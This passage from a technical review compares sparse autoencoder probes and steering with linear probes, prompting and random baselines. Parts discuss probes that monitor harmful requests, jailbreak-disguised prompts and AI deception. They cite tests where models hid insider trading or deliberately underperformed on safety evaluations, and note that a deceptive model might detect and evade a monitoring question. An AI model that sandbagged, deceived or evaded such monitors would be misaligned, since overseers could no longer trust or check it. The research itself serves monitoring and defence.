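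Prompted probing takes more compute, because the model has to process the question as well. Tillman and Mossing therefore recommended SAE probes when no extra compute is available while the monitor is running. But an attention probe also works without a second pass through the model, and they did not test one. Their ordinary probes used either the last token or max-pooled activations, and the max-pooled ones did worse. Their results show that pooled latents can beat a last-token probe on a much larger model, but not that the improvement requires an SAE.

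Another positive result from 2025, by Gallifant and colleagues, lacks the same baseline. They pooled latents over the whole text, used all of the SAE's latents, and converted each one to an on-or-off value. Their SAE probes beat ordinary probes that read only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried on-or-off values with their own pooled probes, the results got worse. A survey, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), warns against attributing the whole disagreement to pooling, since the two studies also differed in their choice of latents and classifiers.

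Other work from 2026 gives little reason to think that better baselines were unfair to SAEs. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) found that SAE probes did not beat ordinary probes on eight text datasets from SAEBench. A slower method did slightly better than both, averaging 92.4 compared with 92.2 for ordinary probes. It searches separately for the best sparse combination of directions for each activation vector, instead of using a trained encoder. A sparse description of the activations can therefore keep the information a probe needs.

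SAE probes remain largely untested where positive examples are very rare and negative ones are plentiful, a situation that might suit them. The most unbalanced training sets that Kantamneni and colleagues used had 5% positive examples, but a company monitoring an AI system for rare misbehaviour might have three examples of it and thousands of normal conversations. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) tested several kinds of probe, including SAE probes, on this kind of data. With one to ten positive examples, adding many negative ones raised the AUC of the five best probes by about 0.05 on average, for both spam and dishonest answers. The paper's main results concern how to use the extra negative examples, so it remains unclear whether SAE latents give an advantage.

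### Newer designs

Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether newer SAE designs produced better probes. They compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, from the original ReLU SAE to the Matryoshka SAE, all trained on Gemma 2 2B for SAEBench. For each design, they used the L0 that gave the best probes. Newer designs did slightly better on average, but the difference was not statistically significant and was much smaller than the variation between tasks.

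Over the same period, researchers had clearly improved reconstruction at a given sparsity. Kantamneni and Engels concluded that reconstruction may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about, and suggested training SAEs directly for usefulness or interpretability, even if reconstruction gets slightly worse. The newer designs may still be slightly better at probing, because a small improvement could be lost among such varied tasks.

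### Whether a perfect SAE would pass

In a comment on Kantamneni and Engels' post, Demian Till imagined an ideal SAE that had found every feature in a layer, with a clear meaning for each latent and no reconstruction error. Till argued that this SAE would be extremely valuable for working out how a model computes its answers, but might still lose to ordinary probes for three reasons.

First, the team used one layer for every task. A model might represent a concept with a single feature in layer 12 and have no such feature in layer 20. A perfect SAE for layer 20 would then have no latent for the concept, while an ordinary probe could still combine many loosely related features. Second, the model may not represent some concepts as a feature in any layer. For instance, it might have no feature for whether the second half of a text follows logically from the first, unless someone has asked it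 to check. Third, a complicated concept may consist of many simple features. A probe limited to 16 or 128 latents might not have enough of them, but an ordinary probe can use all the activations.

Some of the results fit the third reason. On almost every dataset, SAE probes improved as the team allowed them more latents, up to 512. But the same would happen if flawed latents each captured only part of a simple concept, so we can't tell from this improvement whether the problem was with the tasks or the SAEs.

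Artificial data can help separate the two explanations. In SynthSAEBench, every concept is a single feature in the layer under test, so none of Till's three reasons applies. The best SAEs still did worse than ordinary probes, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso concluded that the gap reflects a real weakness of current SAEs and not just noise in tests on language models. However, the probes were trained on two million activation vectors, so this result doesn't show how the two methods compare when labels are scarce. Till may be right that even a perfect SAE could lose on some of the 113 tasks, but his reasons don't explain why existing SAEs lose on SynthSAEBench.

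Kantamneni and colleagues accept part of the objection. They write in their paper that even a model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage, and that probing is itself a proxy for usefulness. Replying to Till, they agreed that using one layer favoured ordinary probes somewhat, but doubted that testing more layers would change much. They also granted that the results matter little to someone who wants SAEs only for discovering unknown features. But if SAEs faithfully capture a model's own concepts and those are not the concepts people need, they are much less useful in practice. Kantamneni and colleagues called for practical tasks that depend on understanding how a model computes its answers, which would test SAEs on the work Till considered most important.

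## AxBench: steering and concept detection against simple methods

Researchers can use latents for steering as well as for detecting concepts. In May 2024 Anthropic let the public talk to a version of its model Claude in which researchers had turned up a single latent, and Claude kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. One example can't show how well a typical latent steers, or whether an easier method would do the same job. In January 2025 a Stanford team released *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which compared SAEs with simpler methods on both steering and detection, using hundreds of concepts. SAEs did poorly on both. In later papers, researchers argue that the team steered with the wrong latents.

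### Concepts, texts and ratings

AxBench tested two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, using 500 concepts per layer from Neuronpedia, a website that labels latents with short automated descriptions of when they fire. Every concept therefore came with a latent that was supposed to represent it. Whether this helps or hurts SAEs depends on how accurate the labels are.

A language model then wrote texts with and without each concept. Methods that learn from labels got 144 training examples per concept. The detection test was scored by AUC and, unlike the training data, also contained "hard negatives", which resemble the concept without being examples of it.

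For steering, the model answers ten ordinary instructions per concept. Five are for choosing how strongly to steer, and the other five count towards the score. GPT-4o mini rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it contains the concept, whether it follows the instruction and whether it is fluent. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

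If any rating is 0, the score is 0. An unsteered model's answer normally doesn't include the concept, so it scores 0 however good it is. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives two examples from its own steering experiments. With an "alcohol" latent turned up, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned against excessive drinking. The ratings were 2, 2 and 1, for a score of 1.5. With a "China" latent turned up, the model answered a question about sights in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. That answer got full marks for the concept but 0 for the instruction, so it scored 0.

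### Difference-in-means and ReFT-r1

The simplest competitor that works on activations is difference-in-means. Researchers average the activations on texts with the concept, average those on texts without it, and subtract:

direction = (average with the concept) − (average without it)

Suppose a model has only two activations. On two texts with the concept they are (4, 1) and (6, 3), and on two texts without it they are (1, 1) and (3, 3). The averages are (5, 2) and (2, 2), and the direction is the difference between them, (3, 0). To detect the concept in a new text, researchers multiply each activation by the corresponding number in the direction and add the results. The four texts would score 12, 18, 3 and 9. To steer, they add a multiple of the direction to the activations. Adding it once turns (1, 1) into (4, 1), which matches the first text with the concept. Adding it ten times gives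 (31, 1), which is unlike anything the model normally produces, so the output would probably be nonsense.

A direction that is good for detecting a concept can be bad for steering. In these texts, both activations rise and fall together for a reason unrelated to the concept. A linear probe can cancel this out by subtracting the second activation from the first, which gives the texts scores of 3, 3, 0 and 0 and separates them more cleanly. But steering along the probe's direction, (1, −1), would push the second activation down, which the concept never does.

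Wu and colleagues also entered a method of their own, ReFT-r1, which gave them a stake in the result. It learns one direction, w, for both tasks:

aₜ = ReLU(xₜ · w)

x′ₜ = xₜ + m w

Here xₜ is the activation vector for token t, and aₜ is how strongly the method detects the concept at that token. The average of the k largest values of aₜ in the text is m. Training adjusts w until the model with the altered activations x′ₜ accurately predicts texts that contain the concept. It also penalises every aₜ outside the top k, so that w responds to only a few tokens.

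### Two ways of picking a latent, and the scores

Wu and colleagues tested SAEs in two ways. In the first, they used the latent whose Neuronpedia label had supplied the concept. In the second, SAE-A, they ignored the label and searched the whole SAE for the latent whose highest activation in a text best separated training examples with the concept from those without it. SAE-A therefore used the same labelled data as difference-in-means.

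The other competitors included prompting and two kinds of fine-tuning. In the steering test, the prompting method has a language model write an instruction to include the concept. LoRA trains a small addition to the model's weights, and LoReFT trains a small change to its activations. For detection there was also a "bag of words" classifier, which looks only at which words a text contains. These are averages over the four layers:

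| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent from its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE-A, latent chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Bag of words | 0.914 | – |

Most of the SAE's deficit in concept detection came from the choice of latent. Using labelled texts to choose it, as SAE-A does, raised the AUC from 0.695 to 0.917. The SAE therefore usually contained a decent detector, but it wasn't the latent whose label matched the concept. SAE-A was still barely better than the bag of words, which uses no activations.

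In steering, however, SAE-A did no better than the version that relied on labels, so finding a latent that fires on the right texts was not enough for good steering. Wu and colleagues also tried holding the latent at a fixed value, as Anthropic had done, but SAEs remained far behind the trained methods.

According to the paper's subtitle, "even simple baselines" outperform SAEs. This is true, but the margins vary widely. Prompting won easily, especially on the larger model, where it scored about 1.07 at both layers, compared with 0.19 and 0.14 for SAEs. Difference-in-means was only slightly ahead, winning about 59% of direct comparisons with SAEs and scoring 0.158 to their 0.140 at the later layer of the larger model. The linear probe was excellent at detecting concepts but steered worse than SAEs. Only prompting and methods trained specifically for steering did well at it. More recently,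 *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) described a better training objective for such methods, which significantly narrowed the gap with prompting on four sizes of Gemma model.

### Selecting latents by their effect on the output

The first detailed reply came in May 2025. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue that people choose latents by the text that activates them, although steering depends on the text the latents make the model write. They measure these two properties separately.

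To find out what a latent promotes, they multiply its decoder direction by the table the model uses to turn its final activations into token predictions. This technique, the logit lens, gives a list of the 20 tokens the latent would favour most if it acted directly on the output. The input score is the share of the latent's strongest activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, the researchers give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", turn the latent up strongly, and look at the best-placed token from the list:

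P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

output score = P with the latent turned up − P without it

For a token near the top of the ranking, the first factor is almost 1, so the score is roughly the probability the latent gives to its top token. One latent had an output score of 0.81 for words like "hair". At a suitable strength, it completed "She saw a" as a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Another had a high input score, 0.82, for the word "primary", but an output score of almost zero. At low strengths it had no visible effect, and at high strengths it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Few latents score highly on both. High input scores are typical of early layers, and high output scores are typical of late ones.

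Arad and colleagues then reran the AxBench steering test on Gemma 2 9B and dropped latents with low output scores:

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.630 | 0.401 |
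| LoRA, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.602 | 0.580 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, based on comparing their filtered results with the scores in the original paper. Compared with their own unfiltered rerun, the strictest filter raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. The rest of the gain came from using different instructions, a different judge (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and a different rule for choosing the steering strength.

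They also averaged each rating over a concept's five answers before taking the harmonic mean, instead of scoring each answer separately. This can raise the final score but never lower it. Suppose one answer ignores the concept and gets ratings of 0, 2 and 2, while another ignores the instruction and gets 2, 0 and 2. Scored separately, both get 0, but their average ratings are 1, 1 and 2, which have a harmonic mean of 1.2. Comparing these SAE scores with the ReFT-r1 and LoRA scores from the original paper is therefore risky.

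The filtered averages also leave out every concept whose latent failed the filter, while the other methods' scores cover all 500 concepts. In a sample of latents from every layer, a threshold of 0.01 already removed about 60%. This matters little to someone who can use any steerable latent, but someone who needs a particular concept may find that its latent was removed.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, took account of this by comparing filters at every level of coverage, the share of concepts kept. They tested 500 concepts at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, using the original AxBench procedure, and did not see the gains that Arad and colleagues had reported. Their own filter uses an AI agent's descriptions of both what activates a latent and what it promotes. Its area under the curve of score against coverage was 30.5% larger than the output-score filter's and 23.2% larger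 than with no filter, so the output-score filter must have done about 6% worse than no filter. Liu and colleagues stress that this doesn't refute the result on the 9B model, since the model size, judge, instructions and rule for steering strength all differed.

Their descriptions do support the basic idea behind the filter. Among 215 latents for which the agent had found good descriptions of both the triggering text and the promoted output, 71% responded to one thing and promoted another. One fired on text about tourism and promoted the names of destinations such as Malibu. Another fired on the word "progress" and promoted British forms such as "whilst". A label that describes only the triggering text would be a poor guide to steering with either latent.

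*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) also supports choosing latents by their effects. It studied 90 SAEs and found that selecting latents by the change they cause in the model's confidence about its next token raised the steering score on Gemma 2 9B from 0.142 to 0.289. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise found that the latents whose activity correlates best with a behaviour are not the best ones for steering it. Overall, the case for selecting on effects is fairly strong, even if this particular filter does not work everywhere.

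### Selecting latents with labelled posts

Jørgensen and Hansen blame the labels more than the latents. They replaced Neuronpedia's labels with tags that users of Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, had put on their own posts. For each of 11 sites, on subjects from cooking to law, they looked for latents that fire often in posts with a given tag and rarely in others. They discarded tags with fewer than about 50 posts and latents with very low output scores, then kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag.

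To rate the pairs, they used a version of the F1 score that punishes false alarms heavily:

calibrated F1 = 2TP / (2TP + c × FP + FN)

TP is the number of tagged posts the latent catches, FN the number it misses, and FP the number of false alarms. The weight c depends on how common the tag is. With Jørgensen and Hansen's settings, it is about 10 for a tag on 1% of posts. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts have the tag "baseball". One latent catches 90 of them with 50 false alarms, and another catches 60 with 5. The first has a slightly higher ordinary F1 score (0.75 to 0.73), but the second has a much higher calibrated score (0.57 to 0.26). Jørgensen and Hansen suspect that this works because people often leave out a tag that would fit, so a latent that correctly fires on a passing mention of baseball is counted as a false alarm.

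They steered Gemma 2 9B at layers 17 and 32. On several of the sites, the chosen latents scored about as well as LoRA had in the original AxBench results, and far better than SAEs had. Prompting still did better. They had tuned their settings on layer 32 with seven of the sites, but the method also worked at layer 17, which they had not used for tuning.

The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it sounds because Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from the original paper, which used Neuronpedia's concepts, instead of training LoRA on their own. Their tags are simpler, and prompting also scored higher with them, so LoRA might have too. The comparison with difference-in-means has the same weakness, although they could have computed difference-in-means from the same tagged posts.

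Easier concepts don't fully explain the result, though. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered with 100 random latents and their Neuronpedia labels, they got scores close to the original ones, so their set-up was not simply more generous. Latents chosen by their method also steered better than random ones when both kept their Neuronpedia labels, so the method seems to find better latents as well as better labels. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference, which is surprising because SAE-A also chose latents by their firing and gained nothing. One likely reason is that SAE-A had to find a latent for every concept, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best-matching pairs.

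The judge made some mistakes that counted against steering. For example, a "Spain" latent led the model to write a code comment in Spanish, but the judge gave it 0 for the concept. A larger worry is that the method may not carry over to other models, since the researchers could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the SAEs available for it.

### What is left once labels choose the latent

SAEs were attractive for steering mainly because they offer thousands of directions without labelled data for each concept. The output score keeps this advantage because it needs only the model and the SAE. If its gains hold up, they support using SAEs as an unsupervised steering method, though only for some concepts.

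The Stack Exchange results do not restore that advantage. The SAE still learned its directions without labels, but people needed thousands of tagged posts to find the useful ones. Anyone with such posts can use difference-in-means instead, without training an SAE. The closest to a fair comparison is still in the original paper. There, SAE-A and difference-in-means used the same labelled texts, and difference-in-means steered better (0.239 to 0.157), though both scores are low. To show that the SAE adds something, researchers would have to compare it with difference-in-means and a trained method at steering towards the same Stack Exchange tags, and nobody in this dispute has done so.

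AxBench starts with a concept and measures how well each method can produce it. Jørgensen and Hansen instead start with a large stock of latents and tags and keep the pairs that fit. Their result therefore shows that an SAE contains some latents that steer well, but not that it will contain one for every concept a user might want.

They don't recommend steering with SAEs in products. They call it "controlled damage" to the model and expect prompting to remain hard to match. They think steering is more useful for checking labels. If a latent fires on posts about baseball and steering with it makes the model write about baseball, the label is unlikely to be an accident of which texts someone examined. This check requires latents to affect the model in the way their labels suggest, but it doesn't require an SAE to steer better than a prompt.

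## Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

While AxBench took its concepts from the labels on SAE latents, Google DeepMind's interpretability team chose a task that AI companies already need to do, recognising when a user is asking for help with something harmful. In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (March 2025), Smith and colleagues reported that ordinary linear probes did this almost perfectly. SAE probes did worse, especially on unfamiliar data, where the team had expected them to have an advantage.

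### Why the team chose a practical task

Members of the team had designed the Gated and JumpReLU SAEs and released Gemma Scope, but they still could not say how well SAEs worked. They thought current SAEs were clearly far from capturing a model's true concepts, and they weren't sure that a set of true concepts exists. An imperfect tool could still be useful if it helped people find out, for example, whether a model was only pretending to share its developers' aims. The team reasoned that if SAEs would one day help with such hard problems, they should already make something new possible.

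The Google DeepMind team therefore looked for a downstream task on which they could compare SAEs with well-built baselines. They would have taken it as a good sign if the SAE had come close to the baselines while working in a genuinely different way, even if it didn't beat them. If the SAE failed, the task could still serve as a test for later SAEs, just as the unlearning work by Farrell, Lau and Conmy had provided a test for SAEBench.

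This reasoning has a weakness. A tool may be useless until it reaches a certain quality, so failing now doesn't prove that SAEs will fail later. The team also found it hard to decide how much any one result should count, since SAEs might suit some important tasks and not others.

The Google DeepMind team chose harmful requests because other people care about the problem and the results are easy to score. Like Kantamneni and colleagues, the team also expected a probe on a few meaningful latents to rely less on cues that hold only in the training data, and so to work better on unfamiliar requests.

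### Disguised requests and decoys

The team used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and found that probes were most reliable at layer 20. A request counted as harmful if the user wanted something harmful, whether or not the model would refuse it. The harmful training examples came from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions.

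To make the task harder, the team disguised harmful requests with jailbreaks, wordings meant to get past a model's refusals. They also made decoys by placing harmful-looking text inside a harmless job, such as counting the text's words. The training data contained four jailbreaks and two kinds of decoy. The unfamiliar data contained two other jailbreaks and two other kinds of decoy. It also drew on different collections, including one of harmless prompts that models often refuse by mistake. When similar jailbreaks differed in strength, the team trained on the weaker ones. The team used 4,046 examples for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 in the unfamiliar set.

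After disappointing early results, the team worried that its test was unfair to the SAEs. Gemma Scope's SAEs for chat models had learned from ordinary training text laid out as user messages, not from real conversations, so they might lack latents for things that come up mainly in chat. The team tried training new SAEs on conversations and training the existing ones further on conversations. Both methods improved the probes by about the same amount, so the team used the second, which was quicker. Restarting some of the latents or adding the harmful requests to the SAE's training data made no significant difference. The team found this curious and suspected that the test was too noisy to show small improvements.

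### Results on familiar and unfamiliar data

The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. Single latents did much worse and could not fit even the training data, although the best latent from the SAEs with extra chat training sometimes came close to the linear probe.

The team then tried probes with 2 to 50 latents. Five latents closed most of the gap, and about 20 were enough to fit the training data. These probes were nearly perfect on new examples from familiar sources but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, while the linear probe lost almost nothing. The team had predicted the opposite for good SAEs. Further training on chat data closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

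Max-pooling, which had helped SAE probes in other studies, was only slightly better in this test than using only the token that marks the end of the user's message. The team suggested that the model gathers information about harmfulness at that token. If so, a poor choice of tokens for the SAE probe does not explain why the linear probe did better.

A probe limited to a few latents might fail even if the full SAE contains the right information. To check this, the team trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, which includes every active latent. On familiar data, these probes scored less than 0.003 lower than probes on the original activations. On unfamiliar data, they scored 0.048 lower with the Gemma Scope SAE and 0.039 lower with a version trained further on chat data. A drop from 0.999 to about 0.95 means the probe ranks the harmless request above the harmful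 one in about one pair in 20, instead of one in 1,000.

The SAEs had therefore probably discarded information that the linear probe needed for unfamiliar requests. Further training removed only about a fifth of this loss, though it closed about half the gap for SAE probes. Most of its benefit may have come from latents that matched the concept better rather than from a more complete reconstruction.

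The test had limits that worked against SAEs. The linear probe scored 0.999, which left an SAE probe almost no room to beat it, so the results can't show whether SAEs would help on tasks where linear probes do poorly. The linear probe also benefited indirectly from SAEs, because the team had used SAE latents to find and remove misleading cues from the training data.

### Why the SAE probes transferred badly

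Both kinds of probe did well on new examples from familiar sources, so neither had simply memorised the training examples. The team concluded that the SAE probes had relied more than the other kind on cues that worked only in those sources, and had several possible explanations for this.

One possibility, which resembles Till's argument about a perfect SAE, is that "harmful intent" is not a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts. The team thought this could be a fundamental problem, since people want SAEs to isolate concepts like harmful intent. It could also mean that the concept is vague and depends on the labellers' values, but then it is surprising that a linear probe trained on one set of labelled requests worked so well on others.

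Alternatively, harmful intent may be a simple combination of concepts that the SAE learned badly or missed. Better SAEs could fix this, and the losses on reconstructed activations are consistent with missing information. The SAE may also have represented misleading cues as well as real signs of harm, in which case training a sparse probe would not favor the right latents. A person could delete the latents for misleading cues, but the team had already done much the same by cleaning the data.

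The team guessed that several of these explanations were partly true. They also said they were much less sure than before that even an optimal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. This doubt makes the experiment weaker evidence about how well SAEs represent a model's concepts, but the linear probe was still the better detector in practice.

A reader of the post thought the comparison was unfair because the team had started with a human concept and looked for it in the model, while the appeal of SAEs is that they might find the concepts the model itself uses. Suppose the model has a concept of "schmarmful" intent that correlates at 0.98 with the labellers' idea of harmful intent. An SAE could capture the model's concept exactly and still make mistakes on the test. The reader compared this to a general whose foreign troops have a slightly different idea of honour. Understanding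 their idea would help the general predict their behaviour, but would not make them behave honourably in the general's sense.

The reader proposed using SAEs to predict the model's own behaviour, such as whether it will refuse after reading part of a request. That would be a fairer test of whether an SAE has found the model's concepts. But a company that monitors requests needs to detect what people consider harmful, even if the model judges harm differently. The objection also doesn't explain why probes did worse on reconstructed activations. An SAE that captured everything in the activations would reconstruct them perfectly, so a probe would do equally well on the originals and the reconstructions.

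### What the team decided

The team decided to give fundamental SAE research (work on understanding and improving SAEs) a lower priority "for the moment", but planned to keep using SAEs as one tool among others. They called their probing results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". Co-author Neel Nanda told Sam Marks of Anthropic that team members disagreed about how much weight the results deserved.

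The decision also rested on Kantamneni, Wu and colleagues' probing and steering results, Farrell and colleagues' poor results in unlearning, and known faults such as feature absorption. The few clear wins over baselines were mostly in narrow or artificial settings, such as detecting regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. Smith and colleagues argued that no single failure proved much, but that if SAEs were a major advance, good uses should not be so hard to find. They thought SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability soon and might never, and they suspected that the field had invested too much in them.

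The DeepMind researchers still expected SAEs to help in some situations, especially in exploring puzzling behaviour, and did not conclude that everyone should stop working on them. They recommended that SAE researchers put much less effort into the reconstruction–sparsity trade-off and more into finding, measuring and fixing particular faults. They gave Matryoshka SAEs as an example of promising work, and also saw value in reducing the compute needed to train SAEs. They said they might return to the subject if they found an important problem they could make progress on, or if others fixed some of the main faults. In the meantime they planned to study differences between models, models deliberately trained to deceive, and models that reason at length before answering.

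In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* confirmed this position. The team had never thought SAEs useless, but they had not seemed useful enough to justify the field's level of investment. Fundamental SAE research remained a low priority, but the same month *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* presented new SAEs for every layer of ten Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The team produced the SAEs for chat models by further training those for the base models. Training also included a Matryoshka-style loss and a penalty on latents that fire very often. Such latents had earlier led the team to propose frequency-weighted interpretability scores.

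### Deception, moderation and personal data

A month before the DeepMind post, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had tested probes for detecting deception. They trained several kinds on Llama 3.3 70B, including logistic regression, difference-in-means and SAE probes, and tried them on unfamiliar situations in which a model hid insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), logistic regression was best at distinguishing deceptive responses from text that had nothing to do with deception, but the probes' results were closer on deceptive versus honest responses. Most of what a monitor reads would be unrelated text, so the first comparison matters a great deal for false alarms. The second is a better test of whether a probe has found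 deception itself rather than just the kind of situation in which it occurs.

In the OpenAI study by Tillman and Mossing, SAE probes for harassment and violence sometimes transferred worse than ordinary probes that did equally well on familiar data. This happened in two of the four cases tested. The four cases covered a change of language and a change between single messages and longer conversations. But a few latents were enough to capture some concepts. With plenty of training data, a harassment detector using ten latents was competitive.

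Tillman and Mossing also compared probes with asking GPT-4o whether a text contained the problem. Asking was a strong baseline when labels were scarce, but every kind of probe was much better at spotting GPT-4o's own false answers to factual questions. They noted that a much smaller model trained specifically for moderation seemed to match or slightly beat their best methods. Probes may have an advantage because they only read existing activations and need no extra question. A model that had learned to deceive might recognise a monitoring question and hide its deception.

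The advantage that Smith and colleagues had expected appeared in one commercial project. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes probes that detect personal information for the AI agents of Rakuten, a Japanese internet company. SAE probes trained on artificial data worked much better on real data than other probes did. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has a commercial interest in the result. Google DeepMind's December post calls a finding of this kind an interesting counterexample, but adds that the SAE did worse when the data were only in English.

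### How well ordinary probes work as monitors

Linear probes are a strong baseline, but a probe with a high AUC can still be a poor monitor. A company that checks a million harmless requests at a false-alarm rate of 1% will get 10,000 false alarms, so it may need a much lower rate. An AUC of 0.999 guarantees that a probe can catch at least 90% of harmful requests at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but it doesn't guarantee that the probe can catch any at 0.1%.

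Probes with similar AUCs can differ greatly in how much they catch at a low false-alarm rate. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduced Apollo's logistic regression probe, which had an AUC of 0.963 on role-playing examples and caught 87% of deceptive responses at a false-alarm rate of 1%. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by AI agents had a higher AUC, 0.979, but caught only 19% of the runs containing falsification when set to flag 1% of harmless turns. The two studies count cases differently, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable.

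Deception probes can also fail when the data change. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested Apollo-style probes on characters who give false answers and on data with misleading cues. One probe's scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.94 across tests.

Google DeepMind ran into similar problems when it prepared probes for its Gemini models. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which can look very like ordinary security work. Their simplest linear probe averages its score over all the tokens. Their chosen probe takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest, so a short harmful passage can still stand out in a long prompt. These are the shares of attacks that each method missed:

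| Type of attack | Averaged linear probe | Chosen probe | Asking Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations with several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Requests disguised by an AI model | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Another linear probe, which used the highest value of a running average, missed only 1.7% of attacks in very long prompts, but it raised false alarms on 13.6% of harmless long prompts, compared with 1.2% for the chosen probe. The near-perfect score in the 2025 test therefore depended partly on its data, which did not include such long prompts.

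The work informed the probes that Google DeepMind now uses in Gemini. These probes need far less compute than a second language model. Kramár and colleagues found that using a probe and passing only the uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave fewer errors than using either the probe or the model alone, though the uncertainty in this result was large. All the probes they compared used raw activations, so the comparison does not show whether SAE latents would have worked better under the changes that made the simple linear probe fail.

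## Comparisons with random features

Comparisons with linear probes and prompting show how useful SAEs are relative to simpler tools. A null test checks whether the scores mean anything, by repeating the measurement with something random in place of something learned. If people who guess at random pass an exam as often as students who took the course, a pass doesn't show that a student learned the subject. The students may still know it, but it would take a better exam to find out.

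Some researchers randomise the language model, so that it has no learned concepts for an SAE to find. Others randomise part of the SAE instead.

### SAEs trained on random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on random versions of the same models. In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread. In another, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token when it enters the model. A third version was the model before any training. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared.

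In the largest model, the interpretability scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Explained variance was also much more similar between the trained and random versions than between either and the control. Loss recovered is not informative here, because a random model predicts text very badly with or without an SAE.

The latents from random models were mostly simple. One fired on "Stark", whether in Starkville, Tony Stark or the company name Stark Raving Solutions. Such latents can exist because text is sparse before any model processes it, as each passage contains only a few of the possible tokens. Suppose an activation vector is the sum of two token directions, d₁ and d₂, with strengths z₁ and z₂. Multiplying it by a table of random weights W gives

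W(z₁d₁ + z₂d₂) = z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂)

The directions have changed, but there are still only two, with the same strengths, so an SAE can find them. Real models also contain steps such as ReLU, which don't follow this simple rule. In toy experiments, passing word vectors through a small random network made them easier to describe sparsely, so random networks may add sparsity as well as preserve it. Heap and colleagues did not determine which effect explains their results.

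An SAE that finds a "Stark" latent in a random model has made no mistake, and its description may well predict where it fires. The high score just doesn't show that the language model learned anything. To look for a difference that the score misses, the team measured how widely each latent's firing was spread over different tokens:

entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Here p₁ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on the first token, and so on. With logarithms to base 2, a latent that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models, but in random models it was generally lower and did not rise this way. Some latents in trained models had high entropy and good descriptions, whereas in random models the descriptions got worse as the firing spread over more tokens.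 Entropy can't replace the interpretability score, though, because latents in the noise control had high entropy too.

The scores of trained and random models did not always overlap. Heap and colleagues found lower scores for random versions of the smallest models, and they note that the scores had clearly separated trained from random weights in the one-layer model of *Towards Monosemanticity*. The 2024 chess tests also easily distinguished trained models from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because rare words often correspond to rare concepts, while a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be rare. In language, a latent for a single word can therefore look like a latent for a concept.

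### Artificial data with known features

Korznikov and colleagues used artificial data and partly random SAEs. In their test with 3,200 known features, TopK SAEs recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained just as much variance but recovered under 10%. The team counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it.

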